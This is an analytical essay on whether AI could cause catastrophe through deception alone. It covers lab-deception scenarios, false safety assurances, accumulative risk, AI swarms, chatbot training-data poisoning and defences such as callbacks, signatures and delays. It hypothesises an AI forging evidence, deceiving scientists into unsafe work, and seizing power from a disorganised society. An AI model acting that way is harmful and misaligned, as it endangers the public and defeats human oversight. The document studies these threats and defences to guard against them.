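An AI could run a similar operation today by forging evidence that a rival state or company was secretly pursuing a dangerous technology. The lie would be hard to disprove, because a real secret programme would also leave few public traces. But scientists recruited to build weapons in response would still know what they were making, as the Soviet scientists who made nerve gas and anthrax did.

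### A laboratory that doesn't know what it is making

In Yudkowsky's best-known scenario, by contrast, the people who help the AI think they are doing ordinary work. He published a version in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) and returned to the idea in *AGI Ruin* (2022). An AI far more intelligent than any human works out how to make a dangerous microscopic product. It sends instructions to businesses that make biological materials to order, and persuades or pays someone to carry out the last step. Yudkowsky presents this as the least that such an AI could do, and expects a real one to think of something better.

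If the AI makes promises instead of payments, the scenario fits the strict reading of "information alone". It would also avoid the weakness of most other routes, which require the AI to deceive someone powerful. But the scenario would still have to work in a real laboratory.

Experiments often fail, even when experts plan them. Suppose, as an invented example, that a product requires ten steps and each has a 90% chance of working the first time. The chance that all ten work is about 35%. If each step has a 50% chance, the chance that all ten work is about one in 1,000. The AI would therefore probably need several attempts. It would depend on other people to describe what had gone wrong, and each failure would give them a reason to look more closely at what they were making.

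Testing the product would be an even bigger problem, because an experiment that showed the AI whether the product was dangerous might also alert the laboratory. If the AI skipped the test, it would have to correctly predict effects that nobody had ever observed.

Yudkowsky answers that a sufficiently intelligent AI would need far fewer experiments than people do, because it could learn much more from existing data. Protein research offers some support for this. Programs can now predict the shapes of many proteins, which once took years of laboratory work to determine. But they learned from a huge collection of shapes that scientists had already measured, and no such collection exists for the real-world effects of an entirely new product. The disagreement is therefore largely about how far calculation can replace measurement, and experiments on today's models can't settle it.

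Skilled people also ask questions, and a commercial laboratory normally wants to know who its customer is, what the material is for and how to handle it safely. Many companies that make genetic material also screen their orders and customers. Screening doesn't catch everything, but it involves people the AI didn't choose and leaves a record for investigators.

On the other hand, laboratories often do confidential work for clients, and a technician may have no reason to ask what a routine job is for. People have also been tricked into carrying out an attack. In 2017 two women wiped a nerve agent on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at an airport in Malaysia, and he died. Both said they thought it was a prank for a television show. But tricking people into delivering a weapon is much easier than tricking them into making one. The women needed no scientific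 skill, whereas whoever prepared the poison must have known what it was.

A heavily automated laboratory would have fewer people to notice anything odd. If one AI planned the experiments, robots carried them out and another AI checked the results, the deception might have to fool only the second AI. The AI reviewers in *BadScientist* often passed papers that they themselves had questioned, which suggests that an AI checker might approve an experiment even after noticing a problem. But that study tested reviews of written papers, not laboratory work, and a laboratory could stop all work automatically whenever a checker raised a concern.

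An AI could more easily hide a danger inside research that people already want to do. It might assure scientists that a modified microbe can't spread between people, or that an experiment needs less protection than it does. The scientists would know what they were making and be wrong about only one fact. In 1977 a strain of influenza that had disappeared about twenty years earlier returned and spread around the world. Its genes had hardly changed, so many researchers think it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. A common estimate is that it killed 700,000 people. There is no sign that anyone was deceived, but a false assurance of safety could cause the same kind of accident.

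The scientists, their colleagues and any safety committee would all have to miss the AI adviser's lie. Fooling them seems much easier than directing an entire secret project by message, especially if the AI had given reliable advice for years. But the AI would have less control over the result. Most laboratory accidents infect few people or none, so it might be a long time before one of its lies led to a pandemic.

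### Can replication catch the lie in time?

Scientists guard against false results mainly by replication, which means repeating a study to see whether the result holds. Sometimes they do this without planning to, as when other laboratories try a method from a forged paper, can't get it to work and give up.

That protection is weaker when the false claim is that something is safe. People who believe the claim stop looking for the danger, and the first clear evidence against it may be the harm itself. A deceiver who wanted to cause a disaster would therefore do better to convince scientists that something dangerous is safe than to feed them a false discovery.

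| False claim | How long it lasted | What exposed or ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Surgisphere's Covid-19 data | 13 days | Outside scientists compared it with official figures |
| DECREASE trials | About 12 years | A misconduct investigation |
| Lysenko's farming theories | About three decades | A change of Soviet leader |
| American hints of a secret biological programme | Still influential after cancellation | No effective correction |

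The cases suggest that how quickly a false claim is corrected depends on who can check it and whether anyone wants to. The Surgisphere study was public, thousands of doctors cared about it, and anyone could look up the number of deaths in Australia. Soviet scientists couldn't check what American intelligence had told their government, and some of them benefited because it was believed.

Formal replication is slow even when everyone is honest. One large project set out in 2013 to repeat 193 experiments from important papers on cancer. It had completed 50 when it ended eight years later. The original papers often left out necessary details, and some of their authors didn't help. Few researchers want to spend years repeating someone else's work, since journals and employers mostly reward new results.

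A contradictory result may not settle the matter either. POISE, the large trial that found more deaths among patients on beta-blockers, appeared in 2008, a year before the European guidelines that Poldermans helped to write. The guideline committee knew about POISE and attributed its different result to the dose and timing. That was a reasonable scientific argument, but some of the trials the committee compared with POISE were unreliable.

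If ten teams analyse the same poisoned dataset, they may reach the same false conclusion and appear to confirm one another. Their agreement is no stronger evidence than one team's result, because they all depend on the same source. Someone has to collect new data to expose the deception. AI can make it much easier to repeat calculations, but it can't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for a year.

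Replication is hardest in secret weapons programmes, where outsiders can't see the work, and in emergencies, where people must act before a second study is possible. A pandemic could involve both long trials and urgent decisions. In that case, the most useful protection is access to the original records, which would have exposed Surgisphere before *The Lancet* published the study based on its data. After retracting the study, the journal began requiring that more than one author have seen the underlying data.

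## Could many smaller deceptions add up to a catastrophe?

The routes described so far depend on one deception reaching the right people, such as a commander or a guideline committee. Some researchers think AI could also cause a catastrophe through thousands of smaller deceptions that gradually leave a society unable to agree on facts or respond to emergencies. Propaganda has contributed to mass killing before, and misleading news may have discouraged millions of people from getting a vaccine. But in those cases a militia or a virus directly caused the deaths, and AI-made falsehoods have so far had less effect on elections than many people predicted.

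### Decisive and accumulative catastrophes

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt, such as a superintelligent AI taking over and either killing everyone or permanently ruining humanity's prospects. An accumulative catastrophe builds up through smaller disruptions, which weaken society until an event triggers a collapse it can't recover from. She compares this to climate change, in which each greenhouse gas emission makes little difference but the total may do irreversible damage.

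In this process, AI causes a local problem, which spreads because institutions depend on one another. The effects then make the original problem worse. For instance, a false story about a failing bank might reduce trust in the bank's regulator, so that fewer people believe the regulator's next denial. Eventually society passes a threshold beyond which it can't withstand even a modest shock.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined "perfect storm" in 2040. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible, while surveillance, mass unemployment and insecure household devices have also done damage. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and distrust from years of deception makes it harder to restore order. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

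A cyberattack triggers the catastrophe in this story, and deception only amplifies the threat, so information alone isn't the cause.

One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or failing to recover. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, and points out how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But those connections also helped researchers develop vaccines within a year, and no country collapsed. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She answers that this complexity is a reason to monitor them and look for early warning signs. However, she doesn't try to locate the critical thresholds, and without them it is hard to tell a society close to collapse from one with serious but temporary problems.

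### Harms that make one another worse

*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) makes a similar argument in three steps. AI will cause several kinds of harm, including disinformation, cyberattacks, unemployment and easier access to weapons. These harms will interact to create a "polycrisis", in which the total harm is much worse than the separate harms added together. The combined harm could then be large enough to destroy humanity's long-term potential.

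The second step relies mainly on the idea that some harms reduce society's ability to deal with the others. Bales describes four ways this could happen. Inequality could cause unrest and weaken governments, repeated emergencies could exhaust institutions, and rich people could protect themselves and lose interest in fixing the problem. Finally, if deception leads people to believe falsehoods and distrust reliable sources, they may not agree on what has gone wrong, let alone what to do about it.

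Many small deceptions could make a catastrophe more likely even if no single lie did much harm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 1% chance each year of a crisis that could kill millions, and that society fails to contain such a crisis 5% of the time. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one disaster is about 2.5%. If years of deception raised the failure rate to 20%, that chance would rise to about 9.5%, almost four times as high, even though nobody could trace a disaster to a particular lie.

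From there, Bales sees three paths to an existential catastrophe. A few people, companies or states could gain lasting control of the world, people could hand most important decisions to AI systems that serve them badly, or an AI could seize power from a society too disorganised to stop it. In each case, disinformation contributes by making it harder for people to recognise the danger and act together, but it does not cause the catastrophe by itself.

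Bales claims only that this is plausible enough to investigate. He sets aside the ways AI might help, such as by detecting disinformation. He also acknowledges that harms can offset one another. For example, a dramatic AI accident might lead to rules that prevent worse accidents.

### Swarms and false majorities

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) describes a new way to carry out deception on this scale. It defines a malicious AI swarm as a group of AI-controlled accounts that have lasting identities and memories and pursue a shared goal with little human supervision. The accounts vary what they write, adapt to people's reactions and can work across several platforms.

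Older networks of fake accounts often gave themselves away by posting the same text at the same time. The accounts in an AI swarm could each write in a different style and post at different times. They could join a community and spend months discussing football or gardening before mentioning politics. They could also try out thousands of messages and keep the ones that worked.

Schroeder and colleagues are especially worried about false consensus. People often judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, and a swarm can make a fringe view look popular among people who normally disagree. It can also damage the "wisdom of crowds", the tendency of many people's average judgement to be better than one person's. This tendency depends on people making different mistakes, which cancel out.

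Suppose 100 people estimate the death toll of an explosion, and each is typically wrong by 10. If their errors are independent, their average is typically wrong by only 1. If they have all read the same false posts, so that their errors have a correlation of 0.3, their average is typically wrong by about 5.5. With that correlation, asking a million people instead of 100 would barely reduce the error. The typical error of the average is σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*), where σ is the typical individual error, ρ the correlation and *n* the number of people.

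There is some evidence that AI accounts can pass unnoticed in a real community. In 2024 and 2025, researchers connected with the University of Zurich secretly used AI accounts to post more than 1,000 comments in a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Some accounts pretended to be trauma counsellors or victims of abuse. The users found out after the researchers told the moderators, and the outcry led the researchers to abandon plans to publish. But members of that forum go there to hear opposing arguments, so the experiment is better evidence about whether people notice AI accounts than about how easily a swarm of them could change a society.

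Human-run operations have a poor record. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation, used fake Twitter accounts to try to influence Americans. Schroeder and colleagues report that 1% of users saw 70% of its material, and that the material had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They think AI could remove the limits of cost and speed that held such operations back, but they say the harms depend on how platforms are designed and governed.

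### When people dismiss real evidence

Fakes can also do harm by giving people an excuse to reject the truth. Once everyone knows that convincing fakes exist, a guilty person can claim that a genuine recording is fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this the "liar's dividend."

In experiments by Schiff and colleagues on more than 15,000 Americans, politicians who falsely dismissed a scandal as misinformation kept more support when the evidence was a written report, but not when it was a video. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) describes a small German experiment in which people who had seen a deepfake rated all kinds of media as less credible, even after learning that the video was fake. The experiment didn't test how long the suspicion lasted.

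Suspicion that a video is fake can be dangerous in an unstable country. At the end of 2018, after months of illness abroad, Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, appeared in a video looking stiff and strange. Opponents suggested it was a deepfake, and a week later soldiers attempted a coup. Later analysis found no evidence of forgery. But the soldiers cited the video as a sign that Bongo was unfit to govern and didn't claim it was fake, so the rumour may have made little difference.

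Simon and Altay doubt that AI adds much to the liar's dividend. Politicians denied genuine evidence long before deepfakes, and whether people believe a denial depends largely on whether they already support the politician. Investigators can also look for other footage and witnesses. These points are more reassuring about scandals than about emergencies. If people ignore a real evacuation order because they think it's fake, a correct analysis the next day will be too late.

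### Radio in the Rwandan genocide

The best measurement of how much propaganda can add to mass killing comes from Rwanda. In about 100 days in 1994, soldiers, militias and ordinary civilians killed between 500,000 and a million people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. A popular radio station, RTLM, called for the extermination of the Tutsi and told listeners the government would not punish the killers.

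Villages near a transmitter may differ from other villages in ways besides reception, so simply comparing those with and without reception would be misleading. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) used software to calculate where the country's hills blocked the signal, then compared villages in the same local district, allowing for their altitude and distance from the transmitter. Whether a hill blocks the signal should have nothing to do with how violent the villagers would otherwise have been. The study measured participation by the number of people later prosecuted, about 77,000 for organised militia violence and 432,000 for violence by individuals.

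Villages with better RTLM reception had more killers. As a check, he looked at reception of the other national station, which was much less extreme, and found no effect. He estimated that RTLM was responsible for about 10% of overall participation, or 51,000 people, and for about 29% of militia violence and 6.5% of individual violence.

Most of the broadcasts' effect on militias came from reception in neighbouring villages. The broadcasts seem to have persuaded a limited number of local leaders and militiamen, who then recruited others in person from village to village. An AI system that could reach the people who organise violence might not need to persuade a whole population either.

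The 10% figure also depends on how far the signal reached. The average village had reception over less than a fifth of its area. The study's main estimate is that a village with full reception would have had roughly 60% more participants than one with none. Propaganda that reached everyone might therefore have done considerably more harm, though the estimate may not apply to a whole country at once.

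However, RTLM had advantages that a swarm of anonymous accounts would lack. The government backed it, armed militias already existed, the country was at war, and radio was most people's only source of news. The effect was weaker where more people had been to primary school. The political scientist Scott Straus interviewed more than 200 perpetrators, and most said radio was not their main reason for joining in. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and violence in the Rwandan genocide II* quotes his argument that the broadcasts "take on significance only when situated in a broader context of violence". His argument is compatible with Yanagizawa-Drott's result, which measures what the radio added to a genocide already under way.

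If deaths were proportional to prosecutions, the station caused about 50,000 deaths. Yanagizawa-Drott calls that assumption speculative. The estimate still suggests that propaganda can cause tens of thousands of deaths when a state wants the killing done, but that most of the deaths would have happened without the station.

### Vaccine headlines on Facebook

A vaccine campaign involves no militia, so it better tests what messages can do when people are free to ignore them. In *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) combined experiments on 18,725 people with data on 13,206 links about Covid-19 vaccines. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) explains the method. The researchers showed people headlines from 130 stories and measured how each one changed their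 intention to get vaccinated. They used the results to predict the effect of all the other links, then multiplied each prediction by the number of people who had seen that link in early 2021.

False stories did more harm per reader, but few people read them. Stories that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation received 0.3% of the links' 2.7 billion views. One headline from a mainstream newspaper, about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after his vaccination, had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged stories combined. The article acknowledged that the cause of death was uncertain, but most people on social media don't read past the headline.

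Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024) reports that unflagged stories casting doubt on the vaccine lowered intentions to get it by about 2.3 percentage points overall. Flagged misinformation lowered them by about 0.05 points, 46 times less. Allen's "back-of-the-envelope" estimate is that about three million more Americans might have been vaccinated if they had not seen the unflagged stories. The true figure could be quite different, because the experiments measured intentions and the data covered only links.

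Three million people are about 0.9% of the US population. If the same share of the world's eight billion people refused a vaccine during a pandemic that killed 2% of unprotected people, about 1.4 million would die. That is close to the scale of a catastrophe, but something other than the deception would have to cause the pandemic. Covid-19 killed a smaller share of most groups, so the real stories probably caused far fewer deaths for each person they dissuaded from getting vaccinated.

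The study supports both sides of the argument. As sceptics would expect, outright fakes did little harm because hardly anyone saw them. But an AI that chose rare, true stories and found the most alarming headline for each could do more harm than one that made up lies, and fact-checkers would have less reason to stop it.

### Sudden panics

False beliefs can also spread in minutes. On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press news agency's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. On 22 May 2023, several accounts shared a fake, probably AI-generated picture of an explosion near the Pentagon.

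| False report | Fall in the S&P 500 share index | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| White House explosions, 2013 | About 1%, or $136 billion | Within minutes |
| Pentagon explosion, 2023 | About 0.3% | Within minutes |

The 2013 hoax needed a hacked account, so it falls outside the strict reading of "information alone". The 2023 hoax needed no hack and had a smaller effect, perhaps because no trusted agency seemed to be reporting it. Prices recovered both times because anyone in Washington could see that the buildings were intact. Even the larger loss, in 2013, lasted only minutes and was about 1.4% of the $10 trillion that Bostrom and Cirkovic suggested as a threshold for a global catastrophe.

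A bank run is harder to reverse, because a false rumour that a bank is failing can cause it to fail. Suppose a bank has lent out most of its deposits and has enough cash to repay 15% of them. If a rumour leads customers to withdraw 10%, the bank can pay, but if they withdraw 20%, it has to sell loans and bonds quickly, probably at a loss. Customers who never believed the rumour then have good reason to withdraw their money too.

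In 2025 the British research group Say No to Disinfo and the communications firm Fenimore Harper showed AI-generated rumours about banks to 500 bank customers in the UK. About a third said they were extremely likely to move their money, and another 27% said somewhat likely. The researchers estimated that £10 of social media advertising could shift up to £1 million in deposits. But people who say they would move their money often don't, and the participants had no chance to hear the bank's reply.

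A real bank run can happen very quickly. On 9 March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank, many of whom knew one another and were exchanging messages online, withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits. But the bank had real losses, and most of its deposits were too large for the government's guarantee to cover. Ordinary savers, whose deposits are usually fully covered, have less reason to run, and central banks can lend to a sound bank that is short of cash. A rumour would probably have to hit many weak banks at once to cause a lasting economic crisis, and more would have to go wrong for that crisis to kill millions.

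### Why sceptics call the fear overblown

In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue that AI will have at most a modest effect on misinformation, whether by increasing its quantity, improving its quality or personalising it. Simon and Altay extended the argument two years later, after a year in which nearly half the world's population could vote in a national election.

Simon and Altay first argue that demand limits how much misinformation people consume. The internet already contains far more misinformation than anyone reads, and it is usually free. People who consume a lot of it tend to seek it out because they distrust institutions or are strongly partisan. A larger supply would change little unless these people were having trouble finding enough. Simon and Altay cite a 2024 review by Budak and colleagues, who found "a pattern of low exposure to false and inflammatory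 content", concentrated in a small group with strong motives for looking for it.

Falsehoods also have to compete for attention. AI makes messages easier to write, but it doesn't give people more time to read them. Most people get their news from a few familiar outlets, which would lose their audience's trust if they were caught using AI to deceive. Most people would not see better fakes on obscure websites. AI can improve honest journalism too. Reliable news is so much more common that, Simon and colleagues calculate, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news for misinformation to benefit more overall.

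Even people who see a political message rarely change their minds. Simon and Altay cite an analysis of 40 field experiments on American general elections, in which advertising and campaign contact had, on average, no effect on which candidate people chose. In another experiment, a campaign showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 advertisements each over eight months, and turnout changed only very slightly. Laboratory conversations with AI have moved opinions by much more, but people were paid to take part.

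Simon and Altay also respond to the worry that AI companions will influence people as much as a spouse does. Couples often share political views, but mainly because people choose partners who already agree with them. There is little evidence that spouses change each other's views through argument, so Simon and Altay see no reason to expect a chatbot to do much better.

They think the alarm itself does harm, because it can make people distrust accurate news and distract them from older threats to democracy, such as politicians who lie or stop people from voting. They explain the alarm partly as another of the panics that new media have repeatedly set off. They also point out that technology companies benefit when people believe their products are extraordinarily powerful.

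Most of this evidence concerns elections, in which a campaign has to influence many people slightly. It is less reassuring about catastrophes that require only a few people to act, such as the local leaders in Rwanda. But it is strong evidence against the idea that more falsehoods alone would destroy a society's ability to tell what is true.

### What happened at the polls

The elections of 2024 largely bore the sceptics out. Simon and Altay collected counts from several countries, and AI-made material was a small part of the misleading or viral content in all of them:

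| Where | What was counted | Share made with AI |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | About 1% |
| Bangladesh | Content checked by fact-checkers | 1.9% (deepfakes only) |
| United States | Election misinformation logged by the News Literacy Project | About 6% |
| Meta's platforms worldwide | Fact-checked election misinformation | Under 1% |
| Logically Facts, a fact-checking organisation | 1,695 fact-checks | 1.35% |

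The Alan Turing Institute found only 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes during the British general election, and 11 during the European and French elections combined. Much of the AI material elsewhere was satire, openly artificial propaganda or translation. People who wanted to mislead voters mostly used older methods, such as putting false captions on real pictures.

These counts may miss the best fakes, and they measure shares of fact-checked items rather than shares of what people saw. But Simon and Altay point out that if AI had swayed large numbers of voters, it should have left traces such as unexplained gaps between polls and results.

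Two days before Slovakia's 2023 election, a fake recording went viral in which a pro-European candidate seemed to discuss rigging the vote. He lost, but nobody has shown that the recording changed the result, although some people called this the first election decided by a deepfake. Distrust of institutions and sympathy for Russia were already widespread in Slovakia. In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a fake news bulletin showed Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race, but she won with 63% of the vote.

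Romania is a harder case for the sceptics. In December 2024 its constitutional court cancelled a presidential election after a little-known candidate, Călin Georgescu, unexpectedly won the first round. Intelligence documents described a coordinated TikTok campaign involving about 25,000 accounts. Nobody has established how many votes it changed or how much it relied on AI. Still, suspicion of a swarm-like operation helped overturn a national vote. Schroeder and colleagues warn that doubts about institutions could similarly make it acceptable to postpone elections or reject results. Romania held a new election five months later, and its institutions survived.

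The most recent large test was the American midterm elections of November 2026. Researchers have had only a few weeks to study them, and assembling the evidence about the 2024 elections took many months.

### Where the evidence is thinner

The sceptics' figures come from a period when AI-made fakes were still new. Dufour and colleagues studied images that fact-checkers had examined up to late 2023, and found that AI-made ones were rare until spring 2023 and then increased quickly. AI fakes were far more common in the 2026 war with Iran than in the 2024 elections. The 1% figure is therefore no longer a reliable guide to how common they are, though more fakes don't necessarily mean that more people are deceived.

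Most of the research also comes from rich democracies. Simon and colleagues say they can't rule out larger effects in other countries. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) discusses the risks for democracy and development in Africa. A country with few independent newspapers has fewer people to expose a lie, and fact-checkers and platforms may not work in its languages.

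Before generative AI, Myanmar's military secretly ran Facebook pages that spread hatred of the Rohingya minority, when Facebook was the main source of online news for many people there. In 2017 soldiers drove more than 700,000 Rohingya out of the country and killed thousands. The head of a United Nations investigation said social media had played a "determining role". Nobody has measured that role as Yanagizawa-Drott did for Rwandan radio, and here too an army did most of the killing.

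Private messages are another gap, because researchers and fact-checkers can't normally see them. In 2017 and 2018, false rumours about child kidnappers spread through WhatsApp groups in India, and mobs killed more than 20 people. The Indian count of AI-made messages includes WhatsApp messages, but only those that had already gone viral. A swarm that sent each group its own version of a story might never appear in such a count.

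Chatbots may change the argument about reach more than anything else. A fake on an obscure website has to compete for attention, but a chatbot already has the attention of anyone who asks it for the news. Simon and Altay cite a 2025 survey, covering dozens of countries, in which 7% of people used AI for news. If chatbots became most people's main source of news, an error in one popular model could mislead millions of people in the same way at the same time.

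Outsiders are already trying to influence chatbots' answers. Schroeder and colleagues describe the "Pravda" network, which publishes pro-Kremlin articles on hundreds of websites that few humans visit. The articles are probably meant to be picked up by programs that collect text to train language models. Chatbots can also give slanted answers when no one is trying to manipulate them. The Dutch data protection authority tested four chatbots as voting advisers before the country's October 2025 election. In more than half of cases, they recommended one of the same two parties, whatever views the user had given.

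Simon and Altay reply that companies can program chatbots to link to reliable sources or refuse certain questions, and that on average a chatbot may be more accurate than a user's friends. They also think an outsider would struggle to take control of a major company's system. They are less confident that the companies themselves won't slant the answers, either for their own political reasons or to please a government, but they expect people would notice all but the subtlest attempts.

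## What stops a false message from becoming an irreversible act?

Distrust may build up over years, but an irreversible act usually depends on whether one person or a few people believe a particular message. Their checks on that message are the main obstacle to a catastrophe caused by information alone.

In a hypothetical case, an official manages her country's only vaccine reserve during a pandemic. Late one evening, she receives a voice message on a messaging app from someone who sounds like the health minister. The speaker says a laboratory has found the doses contaminated and tells the official to have them all destroyed overnight, before any hospital uses them, and to tell nobody, to avoid a panic. The message is fake, the vaccine is fine, and replacing it would take months.

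### Calling back and agreeing code words

The official can stop this forgery by calling the minister on a number she already had. The call takes a few minutes and works as well against a perfect voice clone as against a poor one, because the forger would also have to control the minister's phone. In May 2025 the FBI gave much the same advice, telling people to find a number for the person independently and to confirm any new number or account through a channel they had already verified. It also suggested listening closely to tone and word choice, though it admitted that cloned voices "can sound nearly identical". Calling back is the better advice, because people do badly in listening tests.

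The callback fails if the official uses a number from the message itself, or if the minister doesn't answer. A forger could wait until the minister is on a plane, and the demand for secrecy discourages the official from trying his office instead. She may also be afraid to question a minister. An institution can reduce that fear by making callbacks compulsory, so that she is following a rule rather than accusing anyone.

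The FBI also recommends that families agree on a secret word. Officials could do the same, and asking for the word takes seconds. A correct answer proves only that the caller knows the word. An impostor might have learned it by phoning the minister, pretending to be the official and asking for it, so it's safest to use each word once.

A short code is also weak against an AI that can call many people. Suppose 1,000 officials each have one code word from a list of 2,000, and an AI guesses once with each official. It has about a 39% chance of guessing at least one word correctly. With two words each, there are four million combinations and the chance falls to about 0.025%.

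### Checking the message itself

A digital signature lets a computer check the message. The minister's device uses a secret number, called a private key, to calculate a signature from the message, and the official's device tests the signature with a matching public key. If anyone changes a word of the message, the test fails. The check takes a fraction of a second, though issuing keys to everyone takes much longer.

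A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed that exact message, but not that the minister was the one who used the key, or that he was right. The official also needs to know that the public key is the minister's. On the web, organisations called certificate authorities vouch for who owns a public key, but thieves can steal their keys too. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) links to a notice about compromised private keys associated with eight subordinate authorities of one company, eMudhra. Encrypted messaging apps also use keys, but these show only which account sent a message, and an impostor can open an account under the minister's name.

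Cameras and editing programs can attach provenance data to a file, which is a signed record of how they made or changed it. A viewer can check this record in seconds. The record can't show that the scene was genuine, because a camera can film an actor or a screen playing a deepfake. Buchanan (2026) also showed, in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, that people can forge the record on Android phones, including for AI-generated pictures. Most genuine recordings have no provenance data, so its absence is not a reason to reject a recording.

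A watermark is a hidden pattern that some AI programs put into the media they generate. Software can check for one in seconds, and finding it is good evidence that AI made the file. A missing watermark is only weak evidence that a file is genuine, because the forger may have used a program that doesn't add one. Bengio and colleagues also warn that skilled people can remove watermarks. Someone could also add one to a genuine recording to discredit it.

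Automated detectors look for other traces of AI. They are also quick, but Bengio and colleagues report that they do about 50% worse on real-world fakes than on test sets. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra and colleagues tested freely available detectors on fakes that had circulated online in 2024. Performance was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on older test sets. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic specialists. Detectors learn from past fakes, and audio from a new cloning program or a poor phone recording may lack the traces they learned to find. The official should therefore still make the call when a detector returns "probably genuine".

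### A second person and a delay

The official's agency could require a second person to approve the destruction of any vaccine. This would add minutes if a colleague is on duty and hours if not. A second approval shows that two people agreed, which is useful only if they judged separately. Suppose each person would believe the forgery 10% of the time. If their judgements are independent, it fools both 1% of the time. But if the second person copies the first in half of cases, it fools both 5.5% of the time. If both always make the same judgement, the rule gives no protection.

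Before the planned boarding of the Chinese ship in 2026, many people acted on one false intelligence report. To avoid this, the second person should have to consult a different source, such as the laboratory's original test results.

A mandatory delay gives other checks time to work. If there is a 10% chance each hour that someone discovers the forgery, the chance that they discover it before the order is carried out is 10% with a one-hour delay and about 92% with a 24-hour delay. Fideuram noticed irregularities soon after sending its €95 million, so holding the transfer for a day might have saved the money. But a delay doesn't help if the order is secret and nobody is checking it. Rules about delays also tend to have exceptions for emergencies, and a forger will claim that there is one.

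The official could instead lock up the vaccine overnight. This keeps it away from patients if the warning is true and does little harm if it's false. Many irreversible orders have a reversible substitute like this, and an institution can choose it before anyone is under pressure.

### When the message comes from the real account

Now suppose the impostor has taken over the minister's real account. The message appears beneath months of genuine conversation, which the impostor can read and imitate. If the official replies in the app to ask whether the order is real, the impostor will answer that it is.

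Such takeovers are a real danger. NASCUS's *Recent Cybersecurity Alerts* (2026) reprints a 20 March 2026 notice from the FBI and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, about Russian intelligence services trying to phish users of commercial messaging apps, including current and former US officials and military personnel. Entering an account with a stolen password goes beyond the strict reading of "information alone".

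A forged laboratory report may also have deceived the minister into sending the message himself. In that case he will confirm the order, give the right code word and sign it.

| Check | Impostor's own account | Minister's account, taken over | Minister deceived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replying in the app | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Calling a known number | Stops it | Stops it, unless the impostor also controls the phone | Fails |
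| Code word agreed in person | Stops it | Stops it, unless the impostor has learned the word | Fails |
| Digital signature | Stops it | Fails if the impostor can use the minister's key | Fails |
| Asking the laboratory directly | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it, unless the laboratory is wrong too |

Calling the minister back therefore stops an ordinary impostor, and usually one who is using the minister's account. To find out whether the minister has been deceived, the official also needs to call the laboratory.

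### Hotlines between governments

A hotline lets one government check directly with another. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the American government took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode a long message from Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. The two countries set up a direct link the next year. It carried text instead of speech, which gave translators time to work and let leaders think before they replied. Messages now take minutes, although writing and translating a careful answer can take much longer.

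A protected line provides good evidence that a message came from the other government, but that government may still be lying or mistaken. Russia's defence minister made his "dirty bomb" claims of 2022 in genuine calls. The other government may also not answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Hotlines work best when a third party forges messages to set two governments against each other, because both governments then have a reason to expose the forgery.

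### What the new cryptographic weaknesses mean for signatures

Digital signatures are only as secure as the mathematics behind them. In a joint statement published on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that each of them, working independently, had discovered flaws in certain codes that internet security relies on. Both made the discovery while testing AI models they had not released. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so a software fix won't remove them.

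The companies said that the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency. Those standards use different mathematics, which cryptographers chose to withstand future quantum computers. Three American agencies had already said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography concerned (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). It had learned of the discovery from its American partner.

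The joint statement doesn't mention signatures, and the companies are withholding their methods. None of the statements from the American agencies or companies names the algorithms (Robinson, 2026, *Post-quantum deadlines scatter from 2027 to 2035*). As far as the privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian understands, the few people who know the details are sworn to secrecy. Everyone else has to work from "analysis and breadcrumbs", he writes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026).

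One such analysis does concern signatures. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, who infers that 256-bit elliptic curves, which many systems use to sign messages and software, are probably broken or much weaker than experts thought. Google has announced that from 15 March 2027 its Chrome browser will stop trusting certificate authority keys that use one of these curves. That fits Valsorda's inference, but Google cites only "increased urgency" and doesn't mention the AI findings.

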